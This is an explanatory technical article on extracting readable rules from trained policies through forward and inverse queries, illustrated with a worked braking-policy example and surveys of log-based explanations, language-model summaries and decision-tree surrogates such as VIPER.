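# Recovering rules of behavior from trained policies: forward and inverse queries

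## Two questions to ask of a trained policy

A policy is a function from situations to actions. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, but it applies to anything that responds to situations, such as a robot arm's controller or a language model. Roboticists often describe a policy as a set of rules. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes it this way and gives the example of a robot vacuum whose policy may include reversing when it meets stairs.

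If a programmer wrote the vacuum's policy, that rule is somewhere in the code. Training instead adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until the network performs well, and the result is a long calculation with no written rule such as "reverse at stairs". Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) point out in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* that such networks learn only from examples, often without the high-level requirements that engineers write for other safety-critical software. Anyone who wants rules has to recover them from the trained network.

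In a forward query, the questioner specifies the situations and asks what the policy does in them, as in "What does the vacuum do near stairs?" In an inverse query, the questioner specifies the behavior and asks when it occurs, as in "When does the vacuum reverse?" Hayes and Shah wrote templates of both kinds of question for robots in *Improving robot controller transparency through autonomous policy explanation* (2017).

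### States, regions, behaviors and rules

A policy takes a state as input and outputs an action. A state consists of the facts the policy receives at one moment, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. For a language model, the input is a prompt. A region, written P, is the set of all inputs that meet some condition, such as "speed above 9". A behavior, written Q, is a set of outputs that meet a condition, such as "brakes".

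A rule links a region of inputs, P, to a behavior, Q. It holds only if the policy does Q for every input in P, so one exception makes it false. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses the same form, "for any input x that …, the neural network produces an output that …", and calls the two halves the precondition and the postcondition. Such rules don't specify how the network gets from input to output, although its internals can help to describe a region. For example, *Prophecy* (2025) presents a tool that extracts rules whose condition is a pattern of activity in one of the network's inner layers.

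### A braking policy

A policy small enough to work out by hand will make the definitions concrete. It receives the distance d to an obstacle and the speed v, both between 0 and 10, and computes a score:

s = ReLU(v − d) − 4·ReLU(v − 9)

The braking policy brakes when s > 1. It is a neural network with two inner neurons. Like many neural networks, it consists of layers of weighted sums with a ReLU after each sum. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

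ReLU(v − d) changes its formula at the line v = d, and ReLU(v − 9) changes at the line v = 9. The score is linear in each region these lines separate, so we can go through the regions case by case.

- Where v ≤ d, the positive term is zero. The score is zero or negative, and the policy never brakes.
- Where v > d and v ≤ 9, the negative term is zero and s = v − d. The policy brakes when d < v − 1.
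- Where v > d and v > 9, s = (v − d) − 4(v − 9) = 36 − 3v − d. The policy brakes only when d < 35 − 3v.

The policy drives sensibly up to speed 9. At speed 5 it brakes for anything nearer than 4, and at speed 9 for anything nearer than 8. Above 9, the braking distance shrinks by three units for every unit of extra speed, so at speed 10 the policy brakes only for obstacles nearer than 5. With an obstacle 7 away, the car brakes at speed 9, where the score is 2, but drives on at speed 10, where the score is 3 − 4 = −1.

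Between speeds 1 and 9 the braking states form a triangle of area 32, and between 9 and 10 a trapezoid of area 6.5, so braking covers 38.5% of the square. The simple rule "it brakes when d < v − 1" would cover 40.5%. The extra 2% is a triangle with corners (d, v) = (8, 9), (5, 10) and (9, 10), where the rule predicts braking but the policy does not brake. A tester who tried 100 states at random would have about a 13% chance of missing this triangle, and would then report the simple rule without having seen an exception.

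A trained network can also behave reasonably in most situations but badly in a few. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) maps the advice of a network for avoiding aircraft collisions. Most of the advice looked reasonable, but for some positions of the other plane behind and to the left, the network advised a weak left turn, toward that plane.

### What the makers wanted and what the policy does

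A set of true rules about a policy is a recovered specification. It describes what the policy does, which may differ from what its makers intended. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy objective the designer writes down), and the revealed specification (how the system behaves once deployed). One of its examples is a résumé-screening tool at Amazon. The company wanted the tool to rate strong candidates highly, and trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired. After several months, its engineers discovered that the tool gave lower ratings to résumés with female-coded language, such as "women's" in "women's chess club captain". They had found a rule that nobody at Amazon intended, in which the region is résumés with female-coded language and the behavior is giving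 them lower ratings.

A recovered specification is close to what Rudner and Toner call the revealed specification, which covers behavior that someone has observed in the world, but it can also cover behavior that no one has observed. For example, a rule about the braking policy also covers states that no car has yet been in, including those in the triangle.

The best-known intended specification for language models is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the document is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today", and gives reasons for the gap. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and no training process covers every case. A model may also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons,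 and then act differently in new situations. OpenAI rewrote the document around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), but it remains a statement of intent. Cornelißen (2026) tells business users in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that only practice can show how well the models follow it, and forward and inverse queries are attempts to find that out sooner.

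A recovered rule may be a fault or a deliberate choice. The maker of the braking policy may have overlooked the triangle, or may have feared that hard braking at top speed would make the car skid. The recovered rule is the same either way, so someone still has to compare it with what the maker intended.

### Image and preimage

Write f for the policy. The image of a region P is the set of everything the policy does somewhere in P:

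f(P) = {f(x) : x in P}

The preimage of a behavior Q is the set of all inputs for which the policy does Q:

f⁻¹(Q) = {x : f(x) in Q}

The notation f⁻¹ denotes a preimage, which can contain many states, so running the policy backward need not give a single answer. For the braking policy, the preimage of braking contains every state that leads to braking. These states fill the four-sided figure with corners (d, v) = (0, 1), (8, 9), (5, 10) and (0, 10).

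Now take the rule "in P the policy does Q". It is true when f(x) is in Q for every x in P. Gather up the outputs, and this condition becomes: the image of P lies inside Q. Gather up the inputs instead, and it becomes: P lies inside the preimage of Q. Both describe the same condition on each x, so

f(P) ⊆ Q exactly when P ⊆ f⁻¹(Q).

Programming theorists have long used this equivalence, calling the image the "strongest postcondition" and the preimage the "weakest precondition". Sotoudeh and Thakur apply both terms to neural networks. Mathematicians call a pair of maps related in this way a Galois connection. In the braking example, the rule "when d < v − 1, the policy brakes" fails because part of the triangle lies outside the preimage. The rule "when d < 5 and v > 6, the policy brakes" holds because the whole rectangle lies inside it.

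Forward and inverse queries concern the same facts but differ in what the questioner starts with and wants to find. An inverse query can sometimes settle a forward claim. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, trained a small network to imitate the parabola x²/20. To show that it never outputs a negative number, they computed the preimage of all outputs at or below zero, meaning the set of inputs that produce them, and found it empty.

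The starting point still matters a good deal, because going forward and then back does not return the questioner to the same place. The image of the single state d = 0, v = 10 is "brakes", but the preimage of "brakes" is the whole four-sided figure. In general, P lies inside f⁻¹(f(P)) and is usually much smaller. Someone who only asks forward therefore learns only about the regions they thought to try. Forets and Schilling trained a network to approximate a parabola on inputs between −20 and 20, then asked where its output falls between 100 and 105. The true parabola takes those values at inputs of about −45 and 45, but the network does so between −80.88 and −77.35 and between 68.46 and 71.48. A person searching forward with the parabola as a guide would have looked in the wrong place.

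### Four tasks

The two directions cover four tasks.

| Task | Given | Sought | Example from the braking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a rule | P and Q | Yes, or an exception | "When d < v − 1, it brakes": no, since it drives on at d = 7, v = 10 |
| Find Q for a given P | P | Everything the policy does in P | For v ≤ 1: it never brakes |
| Find all of P for a given Q | Q | The whole preimage | For "brakes": the four-sided figure |
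| Find one witness | Q | A single input that produces Q | For "brakes": d = 0, v = 5 |

Checking a rule and finding Q for a given P are forward queries, while finding the preimage and finding a witness are inverse queries. Sotoudeh and Thakur used both kinds. Their map of the collision-avoidance network is a set of preimages, one for each piece of advice. For a network that balances an upright pendulum, they used a forward query to check that the pendulum stays above the horizontal for a fixed number of steps from every permitted starting position.

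The tasks produce very different amounts of information. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts ordinary verification, which returns yes or no about a rule, with describing the full preimage, such as all the car positions that make a controller steer left. Anyone who has the preimage of Q can check any rule of the form "if P, then Q" by testing whether P lies inside it, and can pick any point in it as a witness. A witness alone is the most limited answer, since it covers only one input, but anyone can confirm it by running the policy once.

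A rule is false exactly when P contains a witness for the opposite behavior, so we can check the rule by searching for such a witness. Ruling out every possible witness proves the rule. If the search stops before finding a witness or ruling them all out, we still don't know whether the rule is true.

### "Whenever" and "only when"

The exact preimage is infeasible to compute for large networks, as Zhang and colleagues explain, so most methods approximate it. An approximation can include inputs outside the preimage or omit inputs within it, and the type of error determines what kind of rule the approximation supports.

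An inner approximation lies wholly inside the preimage, so every input in it produces Q. This gives a "whenever" rule, such as "whenever d < 5 and v > 6, the policy brakes." The rule is reliable but covers only about 52% of the braking states. An outer approximation contains the whole preimage, so no input outside it produces Q. This gives an "only when" rule, such as "the policy brakes only when d < v − 1." The policy doesn't brake in every state where d < v − 1, so the inequality is not a "whenever" rule. Someone worried that the car will fail to stop needs a "whenever" rule, and someone worried that it will brake for no reason needs an "only when" rule.

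A "whenever" rule gives a sufficient condition for a behavior, and an "only when" rule gives a necessary one. An "only when" rule about one behavior is also a "whenever" rule about its opposite. For example, "it brakes only when d < v − 1" means the same as "whenever d ≥ v − 1, it does not brake". Ascari, Bruni and colleagues (2023) prove the general version for computer programs in *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic*. So a tool that can prove "whenever" rules for every behavior can also prove "only when" rules.

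Inner and outer approximations are more useful the closer they are to the true set. The empty set is always a valid inner approximation, and the set of all inputs is always a valid outer one, but neither gives any information about the true set. Here the rectangle covers 20% of the square and the region d < v − 1 covers 40.5%. An investigator with only these two approximations would know that the true share lies between those figures, but not which states in the gap belong to the true set. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that earlier ways of representing a network were too imprecise to give particularly useful preconditions for the aircraft system.

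A rule that does not hold everywhere in its region may still hold in most of it. Zhang and colleagues define a quantitative property for such rules, which is satisfied when the policy does Q on at least a share p of the region's volume. The braking policy, for example, brakes in about 95% of the states where d < v − 1. An inner approximation can prove such a property because it gives a minimum for the share, but an outer approximation cannot, because it may include inputs that do not produce Q.

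### Policies that choose at random

Many policies, including language models, assign a probability to each possible output and then sample one. The same input can therefore produce Q on one run and something else on the next, so "the policy does Q here" could mean either that every run produces Q or that at least one can. Ascari and colleagues show that these two readings are equivalent for deterministic programs that always finish, but differ when a program can run in several ways from the same starting state.

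Neither reading helps much with a policy that gives every action at least a little probability in every state. Suppose the braking policy brakes with probability 1/(1 + e^(1−s)), which equals one half at s = 1 and rises with the score s. This probability never reaches 0 or 1, so the policy can brake in every state of the square but is never certain to.

The usual solution is to choose a threshold τ and count an input as producing Q when the probability of Q there is at least τ. These inputs form a definite set that replaces the preimage, and a rule is again true exactly when P lies inside that set. With τ = 0.5, the set is the old braking region, except possibly for its boundary line. With τ = 0.9, the score has to reach about 3.2, and the region shrinks from 38.5% of the square to about 21%. A rule about a randomized policy therefore means little without a stated threshold.

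If the policy brakes only when d < v − 1, at threshold 0.9, then the probability of braking in any other state is below 0.9. This no longer guarantees that the car will reliably drive on in those states. For example, in a state where the policy brakes with probability 0.6, neither braking nor driving on reaches 0.9.

Probability can also come from the choice of input. Where a formal proof is infeasible, Gopinath and colleagues suggest requiring only that an input drawn from the region produce Q with a probability above some threshold. The policy itself may still be deterministic. The original braking policy, for example, brakes in about 95% of the states where d < v − 1, but it never brakes at distance 7 and speed 10. A randomized policy with a 95% chance of braking in each of those states would brake on about 19 of every 20 attempts from that state.

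## Answering both questions from recorded states and actions

One way to query a policy is to run it, record what it does, and look for the answers in the record. Hayes and Shah built a system that does this for robots. A person can put three questions to the same controller:

- "What do you do when …?" is a forward query.
- "When do you do …?" is an inverse query.
- "Why didn't you do …?" is an inverse query tied to one moment. The person names an action that the robot did not take and wants to know which missing condition explains it.

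Hayes and Shah had in mind people who work beside robots. They point out that even a co-worker who can read the control code may learn little from it about how the robot behaves, particularly when the policy was trained statistically. Their system relies on recorded behavior, so it can handle a neural network the same way as hand-written code.

### From a log to a sentence

The system first logs states and actions as the robot runs. An operator chooses which program variables and functions to record. The system then turns the log into a graph where each node is a state and each arrow is an action leading from one state to the next.

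Someone also has to write a vocabulary of predicates, which are yes/no tests on a state, each with a phrase attached. For example, the test "d < 5" might have the phrase "the obstacle is close". Applying every predicate to a logged state turns the state into a row of yes/no values.

To answer "When do you brake?", the system collects the logged states where the controller's most frequent action is braking. These states are the part of the preimage that the log contains. The system describes each state by its row of predicates and joins the descriptions with "or". The resulting formula is correct for the log but can have as many clauses as there are rows, so the system uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm to find the shortest equivalent formula. It then replaces each predicate with its phrase.

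To answer "What do you do when …?", the system starts from the predicates instead. It finds the logged states that match the condition and reports the actions the robot took in them. To answer "Why didn't you …?", it compares the current state with similar states in which the robot does take the action, and reports how they differ.

### A minimization with two predicates

Suppose the braking policy from the previous section has run in only four states, and the vocabulary has two predicates, "close" (d < 5) and "fast" (v > 6).

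| d | v | Close? | Fast? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | yes | yes | brakes |
| 0 | 5 | yes | no | brakes |
| 9 | 8 | no | yes | drives on |
| 8 | 5 | no | no | drives on |

The policy brakes in the first two rows, which gives the formula

(close and fast) or (close and not fast).

The Quine–McCluskey algorithm looks for clauses that differ in exactly one predicate. The clauses "close and fast" and "close and not fast" differ only in "fast", so speed makes no difference and the algorithm merges them into "close". The answer is then "I brake when the obstacle is close." With a larger vocabulary, the algorithm keeps merging until no more pairs can be merged, then chooses the smallest set of clauses that covers every braking row.

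The forward query "What do you do when the obstacle is close?" selects the same two rows and returns "I brake." If someone asks why the car didn't brake at d = 9 and v = 8, the answer is that the obstacle was not close, whereas it was close in the braking rows.

All three answers fit the log perfectly, but the rule is false. The policy drives on at distance 4 and speed 3, where the obstacle is close, and brakes at distance 5 and speed 8, where it is not. The rule predicts the right action in 76.5% of states over the whole square.

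### Three controllers

Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system on three types of controller: ordinary conditional code, a policy learned as a table of states and actions, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. They report that it produced informative descriptions and helped non-experts diagnose faults.

Even a small vocabulary can distinguish many situations. Nine yes-or-no predicates, for example, allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. A log of 200 actions can cover at most 200 of them, although many may be impossible in the task.

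Suppose the system and an expert describe a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart, and their descriptions differ. The system's may still be right. The expert may be describing how a sensible controller balances a pole, whereas the system describes what this network did in the logged states. The network may have learned an odd but workable habit, or the predicates may have lumped together states that the network treats differently. Comparing the two descriptions can't settle which happened, but running the network in the disputed states could.

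### What limits the answers

Once the states are in a table, a forward query selects rows by their predicates and an inverse query selects them by their action. Both lookups take about the same amount of computation, since each needs one pass through the table. The inverse query requires much more computation only when the system has to put the answer into words. A forward query usually has few actions to list, but many states can lead to the same action, so the answer to an inverse query can need a compact description.

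Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this difference when they adapted the method to teams of robots. Their "What" queries skip minimization, and the time needed grows only in proportion to the numbers of agents, states and actions. For "When" queries the bound is about 3ⁿ/ln n, where n is the number of yes/no variables. The 3 is there because a clause can require each variable to be true or false, or leave it out. Nine variables give 19,683 possible clauses. A team of three robots with six predicates each has 18 variables, which give about 387 million.

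Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the exponential running time by not requiring the shortest formula. Their method groups logged steps by action, then repeatedly splits a group on the yes/no feature that most affects the policy's expected reward. The worst-case running time is quadratic in the number of features and linear in the number of logged steps.

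A faster algorithm still can't express a distinction that the vocabulary lacks. The braking policy brakes at distance 7 and speed 9 but drives on at distance 7 and speed 10. Both states are "not close" and "fast", so no formula built from those two predicates can separate them. Describing the dangerous triangle requires a predicate such as "faster than 9", which someone would think to include only if they already partly suspected the fault.

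The log also cannot show what happens in states the robot never visited. If the table held only its first and last rows, both "I brake when the obstacle is close" and "I brake when I am going fast" would fit it. The rules are equally short but give different actions for the two missing rows. If the minimizer can assign any action to unlogged combinations, it will pick one of these rules without evidence for the choice.

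Scores computed from the same log do not reveal this problem. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) proposes several such scores for written explanations. It treats the recorded actions as the truth about the policy, measures how accurately the explanation predicts them, and counts the recorded states that no rule covers. The explanation "I brake when the obstacle is close, and otherwise drive on" would get perfect scores on the four-row table, but testing it on new states would reveal the error.

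A log can also contain actions that the current policy would no longer take, such as those of earlier versions recorded during training. Topin and Veloso discard every such step, which is easy because they can still run the policy to check.

### Teams of robots

Boggess and colleagues found that the original method scaled badly to teams. In a search-and-rescue task with three robots, a direct adaptation of it answered a "When" query in 72 milliseconds. With four robots, it did not finish within an hour.

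Its answers could also mislead. In one example, an aerial and a ground vehicle must work together to rescue a victim. According to the adapted method's answer, the aerial vehicle rescues the victim when it detects the victim and a certain ground vehicle does not detect the fire, or does not detect the obstacle. The answer mentions two irrelevant hazards and omits that a ground vehicle must help.

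They address this with a relevance filter. Before minimization, people use their knowledge of the task to specify which robots, predicates and joint actions matter to the query. For the rescue question, this cuts the number of variables from 18 to 6. The filtered method answered the four-robot query in 31 milliseconds and a query for a warehouse with 19 robots in about four seconds. "What" queries took at most 25 milliseconds in every test, with or without the filter.

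In one study, 116 participants read the explanations and answered questions about what robots would do in pictured situations. On average, they got 5.2 out of 6 right with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. Filtering made the explanations much easier to understand, but it can also hide a fault. If a robot had learned to abandon victims whenever it saw a fire, a filter that removed the fire as irrelevant would also remove the evidence of that rule. An auditor looking for unintended rules may therefore prefer the longer, unfiltered explanations.

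The filtered method assumes a shared record of what the whole team is doing. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) deals with robots that each follow their own policy and see only nearby squares. With no common clock, the records may not show whether one robot finished task B before or after two others finished task C. The paper's method therefore builds a diagram of the orderings the records establish and marks everything else as uncertain. It still uses Quine–McCluskey, but in the final sentence task A "must" be complete and task B "may" need to be.

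For the largest search-and-rescue team, which had nine robots, the answer to a "When" query contained 9 certain features and 2 uncertain ones. A baseline that applied Hayes and Shah's method to each robot and merged the results produced 54 features, all stated as certain. In a user study, 21 participants answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations for all three query types. The method was less useful in a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, where it returned 153 uncertain features and no certain ones. That answer may accurately describe the records, but few people could act on it.

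The word "must" is also too strong for the evidence. The statement is an "only when" rule inferred from 100 simulated episodes, and an episode in which the robots completed C without A would refute it.

### Showing the conditions as a picture

Long sentences were a problem even with one robot. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) introduced PolicyExplainer, a visual tool that answers "Why?", "Why not?" and "When?" by drawing the conditions as colored paths. It takes the conditions from a decision tree trained to imitate the policy. The tree agreed with the policy on at least 99% of states in the three test domains.

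In one of these domains, a robot can carry two boxes but, because of how the researchers trained it, carries only one at a time. A user who doesn't know this can use the inverse query to ask when the robot picks up a box, and learn that it does so only when it is holding nothing. The user could not have inferred this rule from the robot's stated capacity.

Ten computer science graduate students compared the tool with text explanations from Hayes and Shah's method. All ten preferred the tool's pictures, and several gave up on some text answers because they were too long to follow. Three HIV researchers who tried a version that recommends drug treatments also found it easier to use than the text. The students rated how well they understood the explanations and did not have to predict the policy's actions, so these results concern ease of use.

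PolicyExplainer keeps its "When?" answers short by showing only the three conditions that cover the most states. This suits someone who wants to know what a policy usually does, but an auditor worried about a rare failure needs the omitted conditions.

### Summaries written by language models

A language model can read a log and describe the policy without being given a query. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) tested this on seven agents in simple grid worlds. A rule-based program turned each observation and action into a sentence, and GPT-4 Turbo read 50 episodes per agent and wrote a summary. It did this ten times for each agent. The researchers then measured how similar the summaries were in meaning and chose one at a medium distance from the average, to avoid summaries that were too vague or too specific.

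Some of the summaries contain usable rules. According to one, an agent with a narrow field of view moves forward until it meets an obstacle and then turns, keeping to the right-hand wall. For an agent that acted at random, the model correctly described the behavior as unstructured.

To check the summaries, six experts, all graduate students in reinforcement learning, watched videos of about two minutes and wrote their own. With half credit for partial matches, the model's summaries covered 81% of the points the experts made, and the experts agreed with 82% of the points the model made. They all rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls". The experts saw only short videos, so the scores measure how well two interpretations of the behavior agree, and both could miss the same rare exception.

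Admoni and colleagues also ran a study with 192 members of the public. About three quarters preferred the written summary to a video of selected moments. But participants were not significantly better, in the statistical sense, at identifying the described agent from the written summaries than from the videos on any of three questions. Some praised the text for explaining why the agent acted as it did, and one believed it revealed the agent's code. The language model received only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons in its summaries were guesses.

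In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Crafter, a survival game whose logs can be too long for the model to read at once. The system splits a long log into parts, summarizes each part, and then summarizes the summaries, so it can process a log of any length. However, an exception that occurs once in thousands of steps is lost if any round of summarizing omits it.

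An answer in ordinary language doesn't need a fixed list of predicates, but the language model can still use only the information that the captioning program includes from the log. If the captions for the braking policy contained only "close" and "fast", the language model could not find the triangle, just as Quine–McCluskey could not.

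## Learning readable rules that imitate a policy

A log covers only states that a policy has visited. Investigators who can run the policy can also test it in new states and train a simpler model to imitate it. Researchers call this model a surrogate and the original network its teacher. For control policies, the surrogate is usually a decision tree, a flowchart of yes/no tests such as "v > 9?" with an action at the end of each branch.

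Each path through the tree is a rule. The tests along the path define the region, and the action at the end is the behavior. To answer a forward query, a reader follows the branches that match the situation. To answer an inverse query, the reader collects every path that ends in the chosen action.

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that automates such queries by treating each path as a set of linear inequalities. In their example, a small tree labels a cup of water "liquid" when the room temperature plus the warmth added by a heater is between 0 and 100 °C. If a user fixes the room at −10 °C and asks which heater settings give liquid water, the answer is any setting between 10 and 110 °C. The answer is exact for the tree, but State and colleagues stress that it applies to another model only if the tree imitates that model closely enough.

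### How VIPER trains a tree

Fitting a tree to recordings of the network's behavior, the obvious way to train a surrogate, often fails in control tasks because one small mistake can take the tree into a state the network never visited. The tree has no training data there, so it is likely to make more mistakes. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites a bound on the resulting loss. If the tree errs on a share ε of the states the network visits, its total loss over T steps can exceed the network's by as much as T²ε, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the extra loss.

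Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm called VIPER that gathers data where the tree itself goes. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current controller for several episodes and record the states it reaches. The controller is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
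3. Draw a new training set from the data, choosing states more often when a mistake there would cost more.
4. Fit a decision tree to the new training set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps whichever tree did best in cross-validation. The probability of drawing a state s with its label a in step 3 is

p(s, a) ∝ V\*(s) − min over a′ of Q\*(s, a′).

Q\*(s, a′) is the expected total reward from taking action a′ in state s and then following the network's policy. V\*(s) is the expected total from following the network's policy throughout. V\*(s) minus the lowest Q\*(s, a′) is the most expected reward that a single wrong action in s can lose. Suppose a car earns one point per step for 200 steps, but nothing after a crash. A wrong action might lose one point on an empty road and 180 points just in front of an obstacle. VIPER would then draw the state in front of the obstacle 180 times as often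 as the one on the empty road.

VIPER takes most of its procedure from an older algorithm called DAgger and adds the weighting, which makes the trees much smaller. For a perfect score at the video game Pong, DAgger needed a tree with 7,967 nodes (tests and end points together), and VIPER needed 769.

These values are often the network's own estimates. If a network outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms as Q-values, so the weight depends on how unlikely the network makes its least likely action. Errors in these estimates can hide faults from an auditor. For example, if the braking policy's value estimates marked the dangerous triangle as low-stakes, VIPER would draw few examples from it, and the tree could easily miss the fault.

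### What the trees achieved

Bastani and colleagues extracted trees for four tasks.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score | Result of formal checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (maximum) | 21 | How far each of five states can shift before the action changes |
| Toy Pong, against a wall | 31 | 250 (maximum) | 250 | One flaw; after a repair, proof that the tree never loses |
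| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 (maximum) | 200 | Proof that the pole stays up for ten steps, in a linear approximation |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

The cart-pole tree consists of one test and two actions, so it is easy to read. The trees are also much faster to check than networks. In Atari Pong, checking the tree took less than three seconds at each of five states. Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds to check a network trained for the game at four of the same states, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

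The checks matter because testing can miss failures. In toy Pong, the tree had played perfectly in testing, but a solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, the solver proved that the tree never loses, provided the ball keeps a minimum vertical speed.

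The original network did not have this flaw, so an auditor who used the tree to describe the network would have reported the flaw wrongly. The proof for the repaired tree also does not extend to the network, which may have other undiscovered flaws.

### Fidelity

The usual measure of how well a surrogate describes its teacher is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two agree. For a policy f and a surrogate g,

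fidelity = Pr[g(x) = f(x)], with x drawn from a stated distribution.

The surrogate "brake when d < v − 1, and otherwise drive on" has 98% fidelity to the braking policy on uniformly random states, and the 2% of states where they disagree are exactly the dangerous triangle. A surrogate that placed the boundary slightly wrong at low speeds could also have 98% fidelity, but its errors would be much less serious.

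Fidelity also depends on the distribution of states used to measure it. The same rule has a fidelity of only 80% among states with speeds above 9, but it would have 100% on a log from a car that never went faster than 9.

It helps to measure fidelity separately for each path in the tree, as State and colleagues do. Here the "drive on" rule always matches the policy, and the "brake" rule matches it in 95% of the states it covers. If the tree also tested "v > 9?", the "brake" rule would match every time at lower speeds and about 76% of the time at higher ones. The lower figure would lead an auditor to the fault, but only if the tree included that test.

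Fidelity also doesn't show which way a surrogate errs. The region d < v − 1 is an outer approximation of the braking states, but we know this only because we solved the policy by hand. Another surrogate with 98% fidelity might predict braking in some states where the car drives on and miss other states where the car brakes, so its braking region would be neither an inner nor an outer approximation.

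### Agreement and reward can conflict

Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which the surrogate that agrees more often with its teacher earns far less reward. An agent starts in the middle of a row of states. The best reward, T, lies below the second-to-last state on the left, and a slightly smaller reward lies at the far right. The teacher walks left to the second-to-last state, then steps down to collect T.

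One student always goes left and the other always goes right. In a version where each makes ten moves, T is 30. The left-going student disagrees with the teacher on only one move, but on that move it should have stepped down, so it earns nothing. The right-going student disagrees on nine of its ten moves and earns more than 29. In a longer row, the left-going student would disagree on an even smaller share of its moves and still earn nothing.

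Which student is better depends on its purpose. The right-going student is a much better controller but a nearly useless description of the teacher, because it gives the wrong direction in almost every state. The left-going student describes the teacher well except at the one decision that matters most. VIPER's weighting is designed to produce good controllers, so an auditor can't treat a tree's high reward as evidence that its rules describe the network.

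Li and colleagues raise the related concern that VIPER's data may include states that the tree visits but the teacher would never reach. These states still affect the tree's structure and can make it less consistent with the teacher. Li and colleagues' method, Dpic, uses only states from the teacher's runs. It chooses the tree's tests by how much reward each action would gain or lose relative to the teacher's policy. One version adds a penalty α for every disagreement with the teacher, so a larger α puts more weight on imitation and less on reward.

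High agreement on recorded states does not guarantee similar behavior over time either. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a network that balances a pendulum with a tree trained to imitate it. On the same recorded states, the tree's forces closely matched the network's, although in coarser steps. When the tree controlled the pendulum itself, it rapidly switched the direction of the force, while the network adjusted the force smoothly. A reader of the tree's rules would wrongly expect the network to behave jerkily.

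### The objection that a surrogate describes only itself

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't fully trust any of its explanations.

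Rudin's second argument applies even when the surrogate's predictions match the model's. Suppose a model uses people's age and criminal history to predict whether they will be arrested again. If both are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly accurately from race, even though the model never uses race. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

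The first argument is too strong if it means that no readable surrogate can be exact. A tree with the tests "v > 9?", "d < v − 1?" and "d < 35 − 3v?" reproduces the braking policy exactly, except possibly for ties at the boundary. Such a tree would be valuable to an auditor even if the network stayed in use. A large network, though, is unlikely to have an exact tree that people can read, and a fidelity score doesn't identify an inexact tree's errors.

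The second argument matters less for rules that only link inputs to outputs, since these don't describe how the network computes its answer. But it does point to a problem that surrogates share with logs. When two inputs almost always vary together, the investigator has to test cases where they don't to find out which one belongs in the rule.

### Deploying the tree instead

Rudin's solution is to use an interpretable model from the start. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending equally well. VIPER also ends with an interpretable model, but it first trains a network, then extracts a tree from it and deploys the tree. Because the deployed tree is the policy, its rules are exactly the policy's rules, and engineers can repair a fault by changing a test in the tree,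 as in toy Pong.

Other researchers have extracted short programs for the same purpose. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a readable program that behaved similarly. Their programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to new environments. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports tree programs that match their teachers' performance and that people can edit. A test in one of these trees can combine several inputs, as "d < v − 1" does, whereas a tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate that sloping boundary with a series of steps.

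Simpler rules can still perform worse. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, note that people often accept this loss in critical applications. The half-cheetah tree scored about 4% lower than the network it imitated, and with 9,757 nodes it was hardly readable. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cuts branches from extracted trees to make them easier to read.

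A short tree can also be unreadable if its inputs have no clear meaning. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) extracts trees from agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. A network first compresses the screen into 16 numerical features, and one path in a tree begins by testing whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. This test is precise, but a reader can't tell what it means in the game.

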